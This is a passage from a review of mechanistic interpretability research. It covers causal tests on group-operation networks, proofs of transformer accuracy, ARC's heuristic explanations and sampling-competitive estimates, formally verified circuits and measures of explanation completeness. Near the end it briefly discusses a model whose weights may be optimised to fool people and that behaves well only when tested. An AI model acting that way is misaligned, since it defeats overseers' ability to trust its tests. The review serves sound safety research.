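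The interventions had not revealed what was missing. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets of the kind the account needs, so these networks can't be using it. The results were nevertheless much the same:

| Intervention | Accuracy, shuffles | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Encodings of the two inputs swapped | 1% | 3.85% |
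| Sign of one input's encoding reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of both reversed | 100% | 99.69% |
| Negative sums made positive instead of zero | 100% | 99.88% |

These interventions therefore could not distinguish the coset account from other accounts. The accuracy bounds helped more to decide between them, because they required a description precise enough to reproduce most of what the network computes. A bound of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, however. To prove a bound from the account, Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst case for everything it didn't specify, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. All the networks they examined did have the properties that the two earlier teams reported.

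Wu's account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another, a pattern Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. On this account, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rare one.

### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

The accounts of the shuffling networks were largely compatible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations that conflict. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could list all the possible explanations instead of stopping at the first that worked.

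They first looked for circuits, and found 85 subsets of the network that computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

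For each algorithm, they searched for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm, so the network passed a causal test for two different algorithms.

One reason is that a neuron's values don't determine how to divide them into 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if all values above 0.5 count as 1, and AND if only values above 1.5 do. Both readings can pass if the later neurons also have consistent readings. The network may also contain several sets of neurons that carry enough information for the same step, and a perfect score doesn't show which set to choose.

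Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. The problem also appeared in a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

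These counts partly reflect lenient tests. A subset of the network that can compute XOR alone may not be what the intact network uses, and some of the 85 circuits may be others with unnecessary components added. Many of them would probably fail the completeness and minimality criteria used for the name circuit. This objection doesn't apply to the 159 alignments, which passed interventions on the whole network. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests based on the full definition of causal abstraction. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject a different algorithm.

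They also consider the reply that explanations don't have to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. If someone only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. This seems right for the kinds of input and intervention that researchers have tested. But the OR and AND readings of the neuron above differ on what an activation of 1 stands for, so someone who edits the neuron based on one reading may get a result expected under the other.

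### When two interpretations are equivalent

Counting explanations also requires a rule for when two are the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this idea to test whether two networks share an interpretation without having to identify it.

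Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. It then checks whether a network's internal activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network. If q is the share of comparisons in which its own variant is closer, the score is

1 − |2q − 1|

When the networks share an interpretation, neither variant should be consistently closer, so q should be near one half and the score near 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

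To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and produced 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between these and the two that count. On the task of choosing between two names, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. This matches earlier studies, which had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models.

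If the method is reliable, researchers could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the result to one many times larger. But on the name task, Sun and Toneva used the published circuits to decide which parts they could safely alter, so the method still depended on earlier interpretation.

Their definition would count some of the XOR explanations as the same, but not the two algorithms, even though both passed the intervention test on Méloux's network. The algorithms differ because someone could build a network that computes "A and not B" and "B and not A" in separate neurons without ever computing "A or B".

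## Finding the largest number: explanation as proof

The accuracy guarantees for the card-shuffling networks came from a method that researchers first tried on a simpler task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They worked out how the transformers do this, then used that explanation to prove a lower bound on each one's accuracy.

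Running a transformer on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs also proves its exact accuracy on this task, without requiring an understanding of how it works. Accuracy measured this way averaged 99.92% across 151 separately trained transformers. But the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the list. With 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁶ inputs, far too many to check. The researchers wanted shorter proofs and expected to get them from an account of the mechanism.

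### How the transformers find the maximum

Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. At the last position, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. When a number goes up by 1, its attention score rises by about 1.24, which multiplies the attention it receives by e^1.24, or about 3.4. In the difficult sequence 40, 40, 41, 40, the 41 therefore gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. If the head copies every number equally strongly, 41 gets a slightly higher output score than 40.

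The order of the numbers hardly matters. Removing the effect of position on attention changed average accuracy by no more than 0.01 percentage points. The last number also affects the output slightly without going through the head. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

Each proof consists of a program that takes a transformer's weights and calculates a number b, and a written argument that b can never exceed the transformer's accuracy, whatever its weights are. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Time spent studying the transformer beforehand doesn't count.

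### Fewer cases to check

Knowing that the transformer computes a weighted average makes most of the 16.8 million checks unnecessary. Ignore position for the moment, and fix the last number and some wrong answer c. Each number x in the sequence then contributes

f(x) = e^s(x) × (g(x) + d)

Here s(x) is the attention score of x, g(x) is how far copying x raises the logit for c above the logit for the right answer, and d is the same difference for the direct route from the last number. The transformer prefers c only if the four contributions add up to more than zero. For the sequence 12, 50, 30, 7, the total is

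f(12) + f(50) + f(30) + f(7) = ½[2f(12) + f(50) + f(7)] + ½[2f(30) + f(50) + f(7)]

The brackets are the totals for two simpler sequences, (12, 50, 12, 7) and (30, 50, 30, 7). If the transformer gets both of these right, both brackets are negative for every wrong answer, so it must also get the original sequence right. It is therefore enough to check sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of these three values, however long the sequence is.

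This is called the cubic proof, after the power of three. It also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers and counts a sequence as wrong if any of its simpler versions might fail. These precautions lower the guaranteed accuracy to 95.3%, but the proof takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every input.

Still shorter proofs do not check every combination of three values. They rely on the finding that small numbers get little attention whatever the last number is. The program can then group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume that the input contains the one whose copying does the most harm.

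| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million (2²⁵) | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 2 million (2²¹) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2 million (2²¹) | 34.9% |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on attention | 2 million (2²¹) | 31.6% |

The fourth row shows that much of the lost accuracy comes from finding the worst case for each part of the calculation separately. When two parts depend on the same number in the sequence, this can combine the first part's value for 7 with the second part's value for 50, although the number can't be both. The better method first moves most of what depends on the shared number into one part, which limits the effect of these impossible combinations and by itself doubles the guarantee.

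Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof on the 151 transformers. To measure how much understanding each proof used, they counted the values that the proof's account of the mechanism leaves open. Checking every input leaves about a billion values open, 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 open, and the shorter ones leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Proofs that left fewer values open tended to be shorter. Among proofs that simplified attention in the same way, guarantees tended to be higher for transformers that the simplification fitted better.

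The cubic proof is good evidence that understanding can shorten a proof, because nobody could have written it without knowing how the transformer's parts combine. The correlations are weaker evidence, since 100 of the 102 proofs are variants of one approach to one task. The researchers also acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the transformers.

### Small errors in the worst case

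A proof in effect ablates the unexplained parts of a network, replacing them with whatever values would do the most damage. If 1,000 unexplained terms can each be 0.01 or −0.01, their sum is typically about 0.3 in size if the signs are random, but someone who can't rule out that they all have the same sign has to allow for 10.

In these transformers, the table of attention scores for every pair of numbers is the product of four matrices. One simple pattern, more than 600 times as strong as the next, accounts for almost all of the table, so replacing the table with that pattern leaves only a small error. But when the researchers simplified each of the four matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the resulting proof guaranteed nothing. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices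 out, but that takes more operations.

They suspect that why such errors don't build up often has no short explanation. In a deeper network, the errors would have more layers in which to build up.

### Heuristic explanations

This work was funded by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that hopes to verify that AI systems will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. ARC concluded that guarantees of this kind will not work for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to cover every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Proving that there is no hidden pattern is notoriously hard. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros, because nothing suggests otherwise, but nobody has proved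 it.

ARC therefore proposes to assume no pattern until somebody points one out, and calls the resulting best guess a heuristic explanation. Suppose a curve detector in InceptionV1 receives a strong positive weight from an earlier curve detector. To prove that the later neuron responds to curves, a researcher would have to show that no other neurons cancel the signal. In a heuristic explanation, the researcher assumes that none do, and the explanation can be revised if someone finds one that does.

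Gabriel Wu applied this approach to the transformers that find the largest number. Wu followed roughly the same reasoning as the cubic proof but estimated the errors instead of bounding them, and got much closer to the true accuracy. Unlike the proven lower bound of 95.3%, however, a heuristic estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

### Surprise accounting

If an explanation doesn't have to be a proof, its length and its bound can no longer show how good it is. ARC instead asks how surprising the behaviour remains once we have the explanation:

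total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the unexplained coincidences in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is. Both are in bits, where an event with probability 1 in 2ⁿ has n bits of surprise. A lower total means a better explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The top and bottom halves each process all eight, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. The explanations improve as someone notices more of its structure:

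| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, wherever one half has AND, the other has OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each adds one bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, which reduces the surprise to log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits, per input. Noticing that the gate is OR rather than AND takes one bit.

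The pattern of NOT gates covers 15 pairs of places, so it uses 15 more bits. It makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78% and saves almost exactly as many bits as the pattern uses. The last pattern covers seven pairs of gates and uses seven bits. It makes the bottom half always give the opposite of the top half, because "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". One half must therefore be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

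There is no reason to expect a better explanation than this one, because ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, making a negated copy and joining the two with an OR gate. For a trained network, the explanation is compared with the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. By the same test, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

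ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies the method to real networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest handles two numbers, has 10 weights and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs. ARC's explanation of it takes about 40 bits. Eighteen bits come from checking the signs and relative sizes of various quantities. The other 22 come from two pairs of coefficients that match to within one part in 2,048, at 11 bits per pair. Training probably had to make these coefficients match, so ARC considers the network fully explained.

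The next network has 32 weights, and ARC thinks it more or less understands that one too. A third, with 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. One of them holds roughly the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and in January 2026 ARC could not use its partial account to estimate the network's accuracy well. ARC also built a larger network by hand that uses similar features and is right 99% of the time, but nobody had matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one.

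### Estimates that compete with sampling

By 2025 ARC had adopted a goal that is easier to check. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that a method that reasons from the network's structure can always do at least as well. With the computing time of 1/ε² runs, its estimate should satisfy

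(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the output)

which is what sampling achieves on average. For example, ε = 0.01 allows the time of 10,000 runs. The method may also use an explanation of the network, of about the same size as the network itself. To prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC requires the estimates to be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions.

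The potential benefit is greatest for rare events. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and observing one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate the probability of each with about a million runs and multiply the results.

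ARC calls reasoning from structure "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of it. Its working rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. Suppose a method starts with an estimate of 0 for the average output, then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and finds an output of 1 on each. Unless it has a structural reason to expect the same on other inputs, its new estimate should be 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would give 1.

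In 2025, ARC reported methods that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random point satisfies a set of random linear conditions. It also reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

Its main result followed in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of ordinary neurons with random, untrained weights and random, normally distributed inputs. The method calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running inputs through the network. For example, if a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about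 0.399. Averaging 10,000 samples would typically miss this by about 0.006.

In a full network, the inputs to later neurons are correlated and not quite normally distributed. The method therefore tracks means, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution. Tracking more cumulants takes longer but makes the estimate more accurate in wide enough networks.

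For networks of width n and fixed depth, they proved that reaching a squared error of about ε² takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The theorem requires the neurons to apply polynomial functions and the error to be small (ε² at most of order 1/n²). The experiments used 256 neurons per layer and the more usual function, which replaces negative values with zero. With two hidden layers, the best versions were around 1,000 times better than sampling, and with four they were 10 to 100 times better. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

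They also estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold. With enough compute for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The new method's typical error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that.

These results show that calculation can beat sampling for some networks, but those networks had random weights and had learned nothing. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the standard method. They suggest this may be because the estimates are reliable only for random weights. ARC has since launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve the methods, again for random networks.

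### Circuits with guarantees

Other researchers have kept the demand for proof but narrowed what they prove. A circuit that matches the full network on a sample of images might stop matching if the pixels change slightly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits that provably keep matching. Around each of a set of chosen images, they define a neighbourhood of all the images that differ from it by at most a small amount. The guarantee is that for every image in these neighbourhoods,

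‖circuit's logits − network's logits‖ ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance they choose. Each neighbourhood contains infinitely many images, so no amount of testing could establish this. They join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs, then checks whether the difference can ever exceed δ.

They began with the whole network and removed one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the smaller circuit still passed. The components were neurons in the network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and convolutional filters in the other three. The table compares this with the same search using only sampled images:

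| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the neighbourhoods | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the circuits from the second search hold by construction and are only slightly larger. The sampled search took less than a second on average.

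This test set components outside the circuit to zero. A second guarantee covers the choice of replacement values, a problem since the toy refusal network. Under this guarantee, the circuit must match the network on the chosen images when the outside components take any values that some image in a stated region would produce. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this requirement in only 33% to 63% of cases.

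Hadad and colleagues also show that removing components one at a time can leave unnecessary ones behind. Suppose a network combines the outputs of three components, x₂, x₁ and x₁, with XOR. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Removing either copy alone changes the result, which makes all three components look necessary, but removing both copies changes nothing. They prove that this can't happen if three conditions hold: the circuit has both guarantees at once, the region for replacement values includes the region for inputs, and any mixture of possible activations is itself possible. Under these conditions, adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid.

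The networks are small image classifiers of the sort researchers use to compare verifiers, and verifiers can't yet handle the largest models. The guarantees cover only images in the chosen neighbourhoods and don't establish what any component in the circuit does.

### Scale, readability and the wrong property

Scale is the most serious objection to formal explanation. The proofs about finding the largest number concern transformers with a single attention head, and their guarantees already weaken as the proofs get shorter. Jason Gross told Daniel Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), that no fundamental obstacle had appeared. Gross suggested training networks to suppress activity that has no function, and rearranging the rest so that interference stays small for a systematic reason instead of by luck. Work on the first was under way at the time, but neither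 suggestion shows that the proofs work on a large model. ARC responds to the problem of scale by giving up proof, but its estimates for random networks also get worse with depth, and its detailed explanations had stalled at 432 weights.

A formal explanation may also be unreadable. ARC accepts this and expects that its explanations could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use them to calculate, say, the probability of a catastrophe. This is reasonable if someone only needs the probability, but people still wouldn't learn how the network works. Gross sees proofs as a way to grade explanations that AI systems write. It is hard to know how far to trust GPT-4's descriptions of neurons, but a proof's length and bound are much harder to fake.

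Even a short, readable proof may establish the wrong property. A proof that average accuracy is at least 95.3% doesn't rule out failure on every sequence whose numbers are all below 29, since these make up only 4.2% of the total. Filan pointed out to Gross that anyone worried about rare disasters cares about the worst cases, not the average. Gross replied that the proofs already divide the inputs into cases, so a researcher can give dangerous cases more weight without changing the method, although the guarantees might become much weaker. That works for lists of numbers, where everyone agrees what a mistake is, but to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, someone first has to define one mathematically. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC writes that the group has recently spent very little time on what an AI system should be aligned to.

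ARC has also drawn attention to a critique of its plans by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. He mainly worries that much of what a language model learns has no explanation inside the model. Nothing in GPT-2 XL's weights explains why the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so an explanation of the model has to include this as an unexplained fact about the world. But if it could include any regularity in that way, it could also include "the model behaves well whenever we test it", which is what a safety researcher needs explained. A search for explanations might also waste effort on connections that the model never made between facts.

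Winer replies by treating the world and the model differently. Training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the world in that way. Researchers can therefore safely use samples to learn how often people ask for help with homework, but not to learn how the model will respond. The principle is clear but harder to apply when the model's weights contain information about both the world and the model's behaviour, and Winer acknowledges that ARC has spent little time on this problem.

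ARC also plans to build the explanation during training, recording structure as it forms, because the structure of a finished network could in principle be impossible to find with any practical analysis. If this took as much computing as the training, it would double the total, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe. The plan depends on recognising structure and turning it into better estimates. According to Winer, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and continued failure on simple cases would be "a huge red flag".

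## What a complete explanation has to account for

ARC considers its 10-weight network fully explained because no surprising coincidence remains in it. Most researchers mean something else by a complete explanation. To test the name circuit for completeness, researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from GPT-2 and checked whether the two still matched. Other measures check whether contributions add up to the output, whether removing the circuit removes the behaviour, or how much of a diagram consists of unexplained error. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

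### Attributions that add up

An attribution method divides a change in the output among the parts that produced it. For integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, the researcher chooses a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and changes it gradually, in a straight line, into the real input x. If F is the output, the share of pixel i is

shareᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line)

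and the shares add up to the whole change:

Σᵢ shareᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

Researchers call this property completeness. It holds for the same reason that adding up every rise and fall along a path gives the difference in height between its ends. Averaging also helps with the plainly visible ear that a simple gradient map can miss, because the line from the black image to the photograph passes through images in which the ear is still faint and the score is still rising.

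Arora and colleagues apply integrated gradients to neurons instead of pixels. They also use a faster method, RelP, which calculates the gradients once, while their version of integrated gradients calculates them ten times. RelP needs a correction wherever the network multiplies two activations. If the activations are 2 and 3, the output is 6. Each activation times its gradient is also 6, so their shares of the output would add up to 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each multiplication, which makes each share 3.

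Shares can add up and still be wrong, since assigning the whole change to one arbitrary pixel would also satisfy the equation. Haddad (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, observes that several well-regarded methods don't satisfy the equation but still do well on tests of faithfulness, and concludes that satisfying it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

### Removing the circuit

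A circuit is complete in another sense if the behaviour disappears without it. Let m(S) be the average score, such as a logit difference, when the components in S run normally and the researcher replaces all the others with their averages. For a model M and a circuit C, Arora and colleagues calculate

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M \ C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here ∅ means that no component runs normally, and M \ C is everything outside the circuit. The ideal faithfulness is 1. Confusingly, the ideal completeness is 0, because none of the behaviour should remain once the circuit is removed. The completeness score is the name circuit's subset test applied to a single subset, the whole circuit. For matching verbs to subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to both ideals.

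Consider again the network with two heads, either of which is enough for a score of 3. Its score is 3 × min(1, A + B), and both heads are 1 on the input in question. Starting from a baseline where both are 0, integrated gradients gives each head a share of 1.5, because the score rises only along the first half of the line. Two explanations of this network then compare as follows:

| Explanation names | Faithfulness (ideal 1) | Behaviour left after removal (ideal 0) | Share of the attribution |
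|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Circuits in language models can likewise be faithful but far from complete. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time. They then searched for the neurons behind single predictions, such as "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the". The last two columns give the probability of the predicted word as a share of its probability in the intact model:

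| Predicted word | Neurons in the circuit | Circuit's neurons only | Circuit's neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | 0.961 | 0.905 |
| treasure | 12 | 0.954 | 0.606 |
| eat | 11 | 0.956 | 0.198 |
| table | 19 | 0.961 | 0.008 |

The "mirror" and "table" circuits are equally faithful, but removing the "table" circuit nearly eliminates the prediction of "table", while removing the "mirror" circuit hardly affects the prediction of "mirror". Even when the search could use 50 neurons, removing them left more than a fifth of the probability of "mirror" intact.

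Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways. Another possible reason is that they removed only MLP neurons and left attention intact. Unlike Arora's formulas, theirs do not subtract the model's score with every neuron removed, so any probability attention supplies by itself raises both columns. Their control is also weak. Removing 11 random neurons left 99.8% of the probability of "eat", but so few neurons are active at once that a random 11 would usually include none that contributed.

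### Gaps in an attribution graph

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 contained error terms, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. An error term feeds into other parts of the graph, but nothing feeds into it, and nobody can tell what it stands for. Two scores measure these gaps. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms, averaged so that nodes with more influence on the answer count for more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that a reader can trace back to the prompt without reaching an error term.

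Suppose the answer gets 80% of its input from feature 2 and 20% from an error term. Feature 2 gets 80% from feature 1, feature 1 gets 80% from the prompt, and error terms supply the rest. The completeness score is 0.80, because error terms supply 20% of each node's input. The replacement score is the product of the shares along the path from the prompt to the answer, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

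A cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A simpler design, with a separate transcoder for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Its paths are longer, averaging 3.7 links against 2.3 in one comparison, so gaps of nearly the same size at each link compound over more links. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, both close to the measured replacement scores.

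Shorter paths can also make a graph less accurate. When the model completes an analogy about Copenhagen, the simpler design's graph shows seven steps in which similar Copenhagen features activate one another. The cross-layer version merges them into features at the first layer. If the model does repeat the step, the cross-layer graph misdescribes the model despite its better score.

The scores also don't count what the method leaves out by design. The researchers froze attention, so the graphs don't explain why a head attends where it does. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt", the graph correctly traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it omits why the induction heads attended to that word, which is the main thing anyone would want to know. The graphs also show only active features, but a model may answer a question because something has switched off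 its "can't answer" features.

On unusual text, most of the nodes can be error terms. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written with jumbled capitals and misspellings, for a password-stealing program. Almost every node on the garbled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

### Which question the explanation answers

All of these scores depend on the choice of output and comparison. The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan hold that a mechanistic explanation addresses a contrast, such as why one thing happened rather than another. The name circuit addresses why GPT-2 gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Explaining why it gives any name a higher probability than "the" might involve other heads.

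In integrated gradients, the choice of baseline determines which difference is explained. In the version of the toy refusal network with a constant unit C, the logit difference is d = 2A − 2C, where A is 3 on a harmful request and 1 on a harmless one, and C is always 2. With the harmless request as the baseline, d rises by 4 on the harmful request, all of it because of A. With a baseline that sets every unit to zero, d rises by 2, with A contributing 6 and C contributing −4. In both cases, the contributions sum to the change in d. C therefore helps explain why d is 2 rather than 0 on the harmful request, but not why the network treats the two requests differently.

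The completeness of an explanation also depends on the range of inputs it covers. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) call a circuit local if it matches the model on a finite set of known inputs, and global if it matches on every possible input. Nearly all the circuits found in language models are at best local. For example, DeepMind researchers identified the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task, but these components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

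The required level of detail depends on the explanation's purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that people can interpret a network only at some scale of precision and by some measure of it. Steering a model may need only a rough account, while guaranteeing its behaviour needs a very exact one. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, similarly deny that a network has one correct division into parts. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more truly mechanistic. They conclude that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. This is reasonable if the tests are strict, because a researcher can choose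 a useful level and still misdescribe what happens there.

### Whether more detail is better

Craver distinguishes a sketch of a mechanism from an ideally complete description of it. A sketch has gaps, which words such as "process" or "encode" often hide. The account of the name circuit is partly a sketch, because the circuit relies on MLPs whose role nobody has explained. The claim that middle layers "store" facts is also a sketch until someone can describe how they do it.

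Craver and Kaplan argue that more relevant details make an explanation better. For them, a complete explanation of a contrast contains all the factors that make a difference to it, and no others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver rejects the view that every added detail improves an explanation, since an ideally complete description would often be unwieldy and scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details.

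On this account, an explanation of the toy network's refusals should omit unit B. Omitting it makes the explanation more informative, because "the network refuses whenever A is above 2" covers more cases than "the network refuses whenever A is above 2 and B is above 4", and both are true.

Critics of Craver and Kaplan ask how to decide what is relevant to a contrast, and whether describing the parts of each part always improves an explanation. The second problem is easy to see in neural networks, because researchers already have every weight. If completeness only meant leaving nothing out, the file of weights would be a complete explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that an explanation must also compress what it describes in a way that helps someone understand it. They point out that a zip file is compressed too, but generally gives no more understanding than the original file.

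They also require more than a matching output. Let xᵢ be the model's activations at layer i, and sᵢ the values that the explanation predicts for that layer. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" on a set of inputs to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i, for every input in the set

so that the causal chain has no gaps. Like the full definition of causal abstraction, this would exclude an account with an invented step. It also requires a map from activations to variables such as "carry the 1", with the risk of parasite features that such maps bring.

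Even a faithful account of the network may not explain an AI system built around it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a system may search the web, call other models or choose among several drafts. An explanation of how the network ranks possible next words then leaves out much of what determines the system's behaviour.

### The cost of brevity

A reader has to keep track of every component that an explanation names, so shorter explanations are easier to use. They also leave more out. The team that makes attribution graphs pruned one graph to several sizes:

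| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The team's default setting keeps 55 nodes. Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.12 to the score, but the last 99 nodes add only 0.04, so a reader soon has to study many more nodes for a slightly more complete explanation.

Arora and colleagues had to shorten an explanation by hand. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method marked 257 neurons as important. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups altered the model's top answer, roughly as expected from the labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. The shortened explanation therefore includes neurons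 that affect the answer, but it covers fewer than a tenth of those marked as important. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

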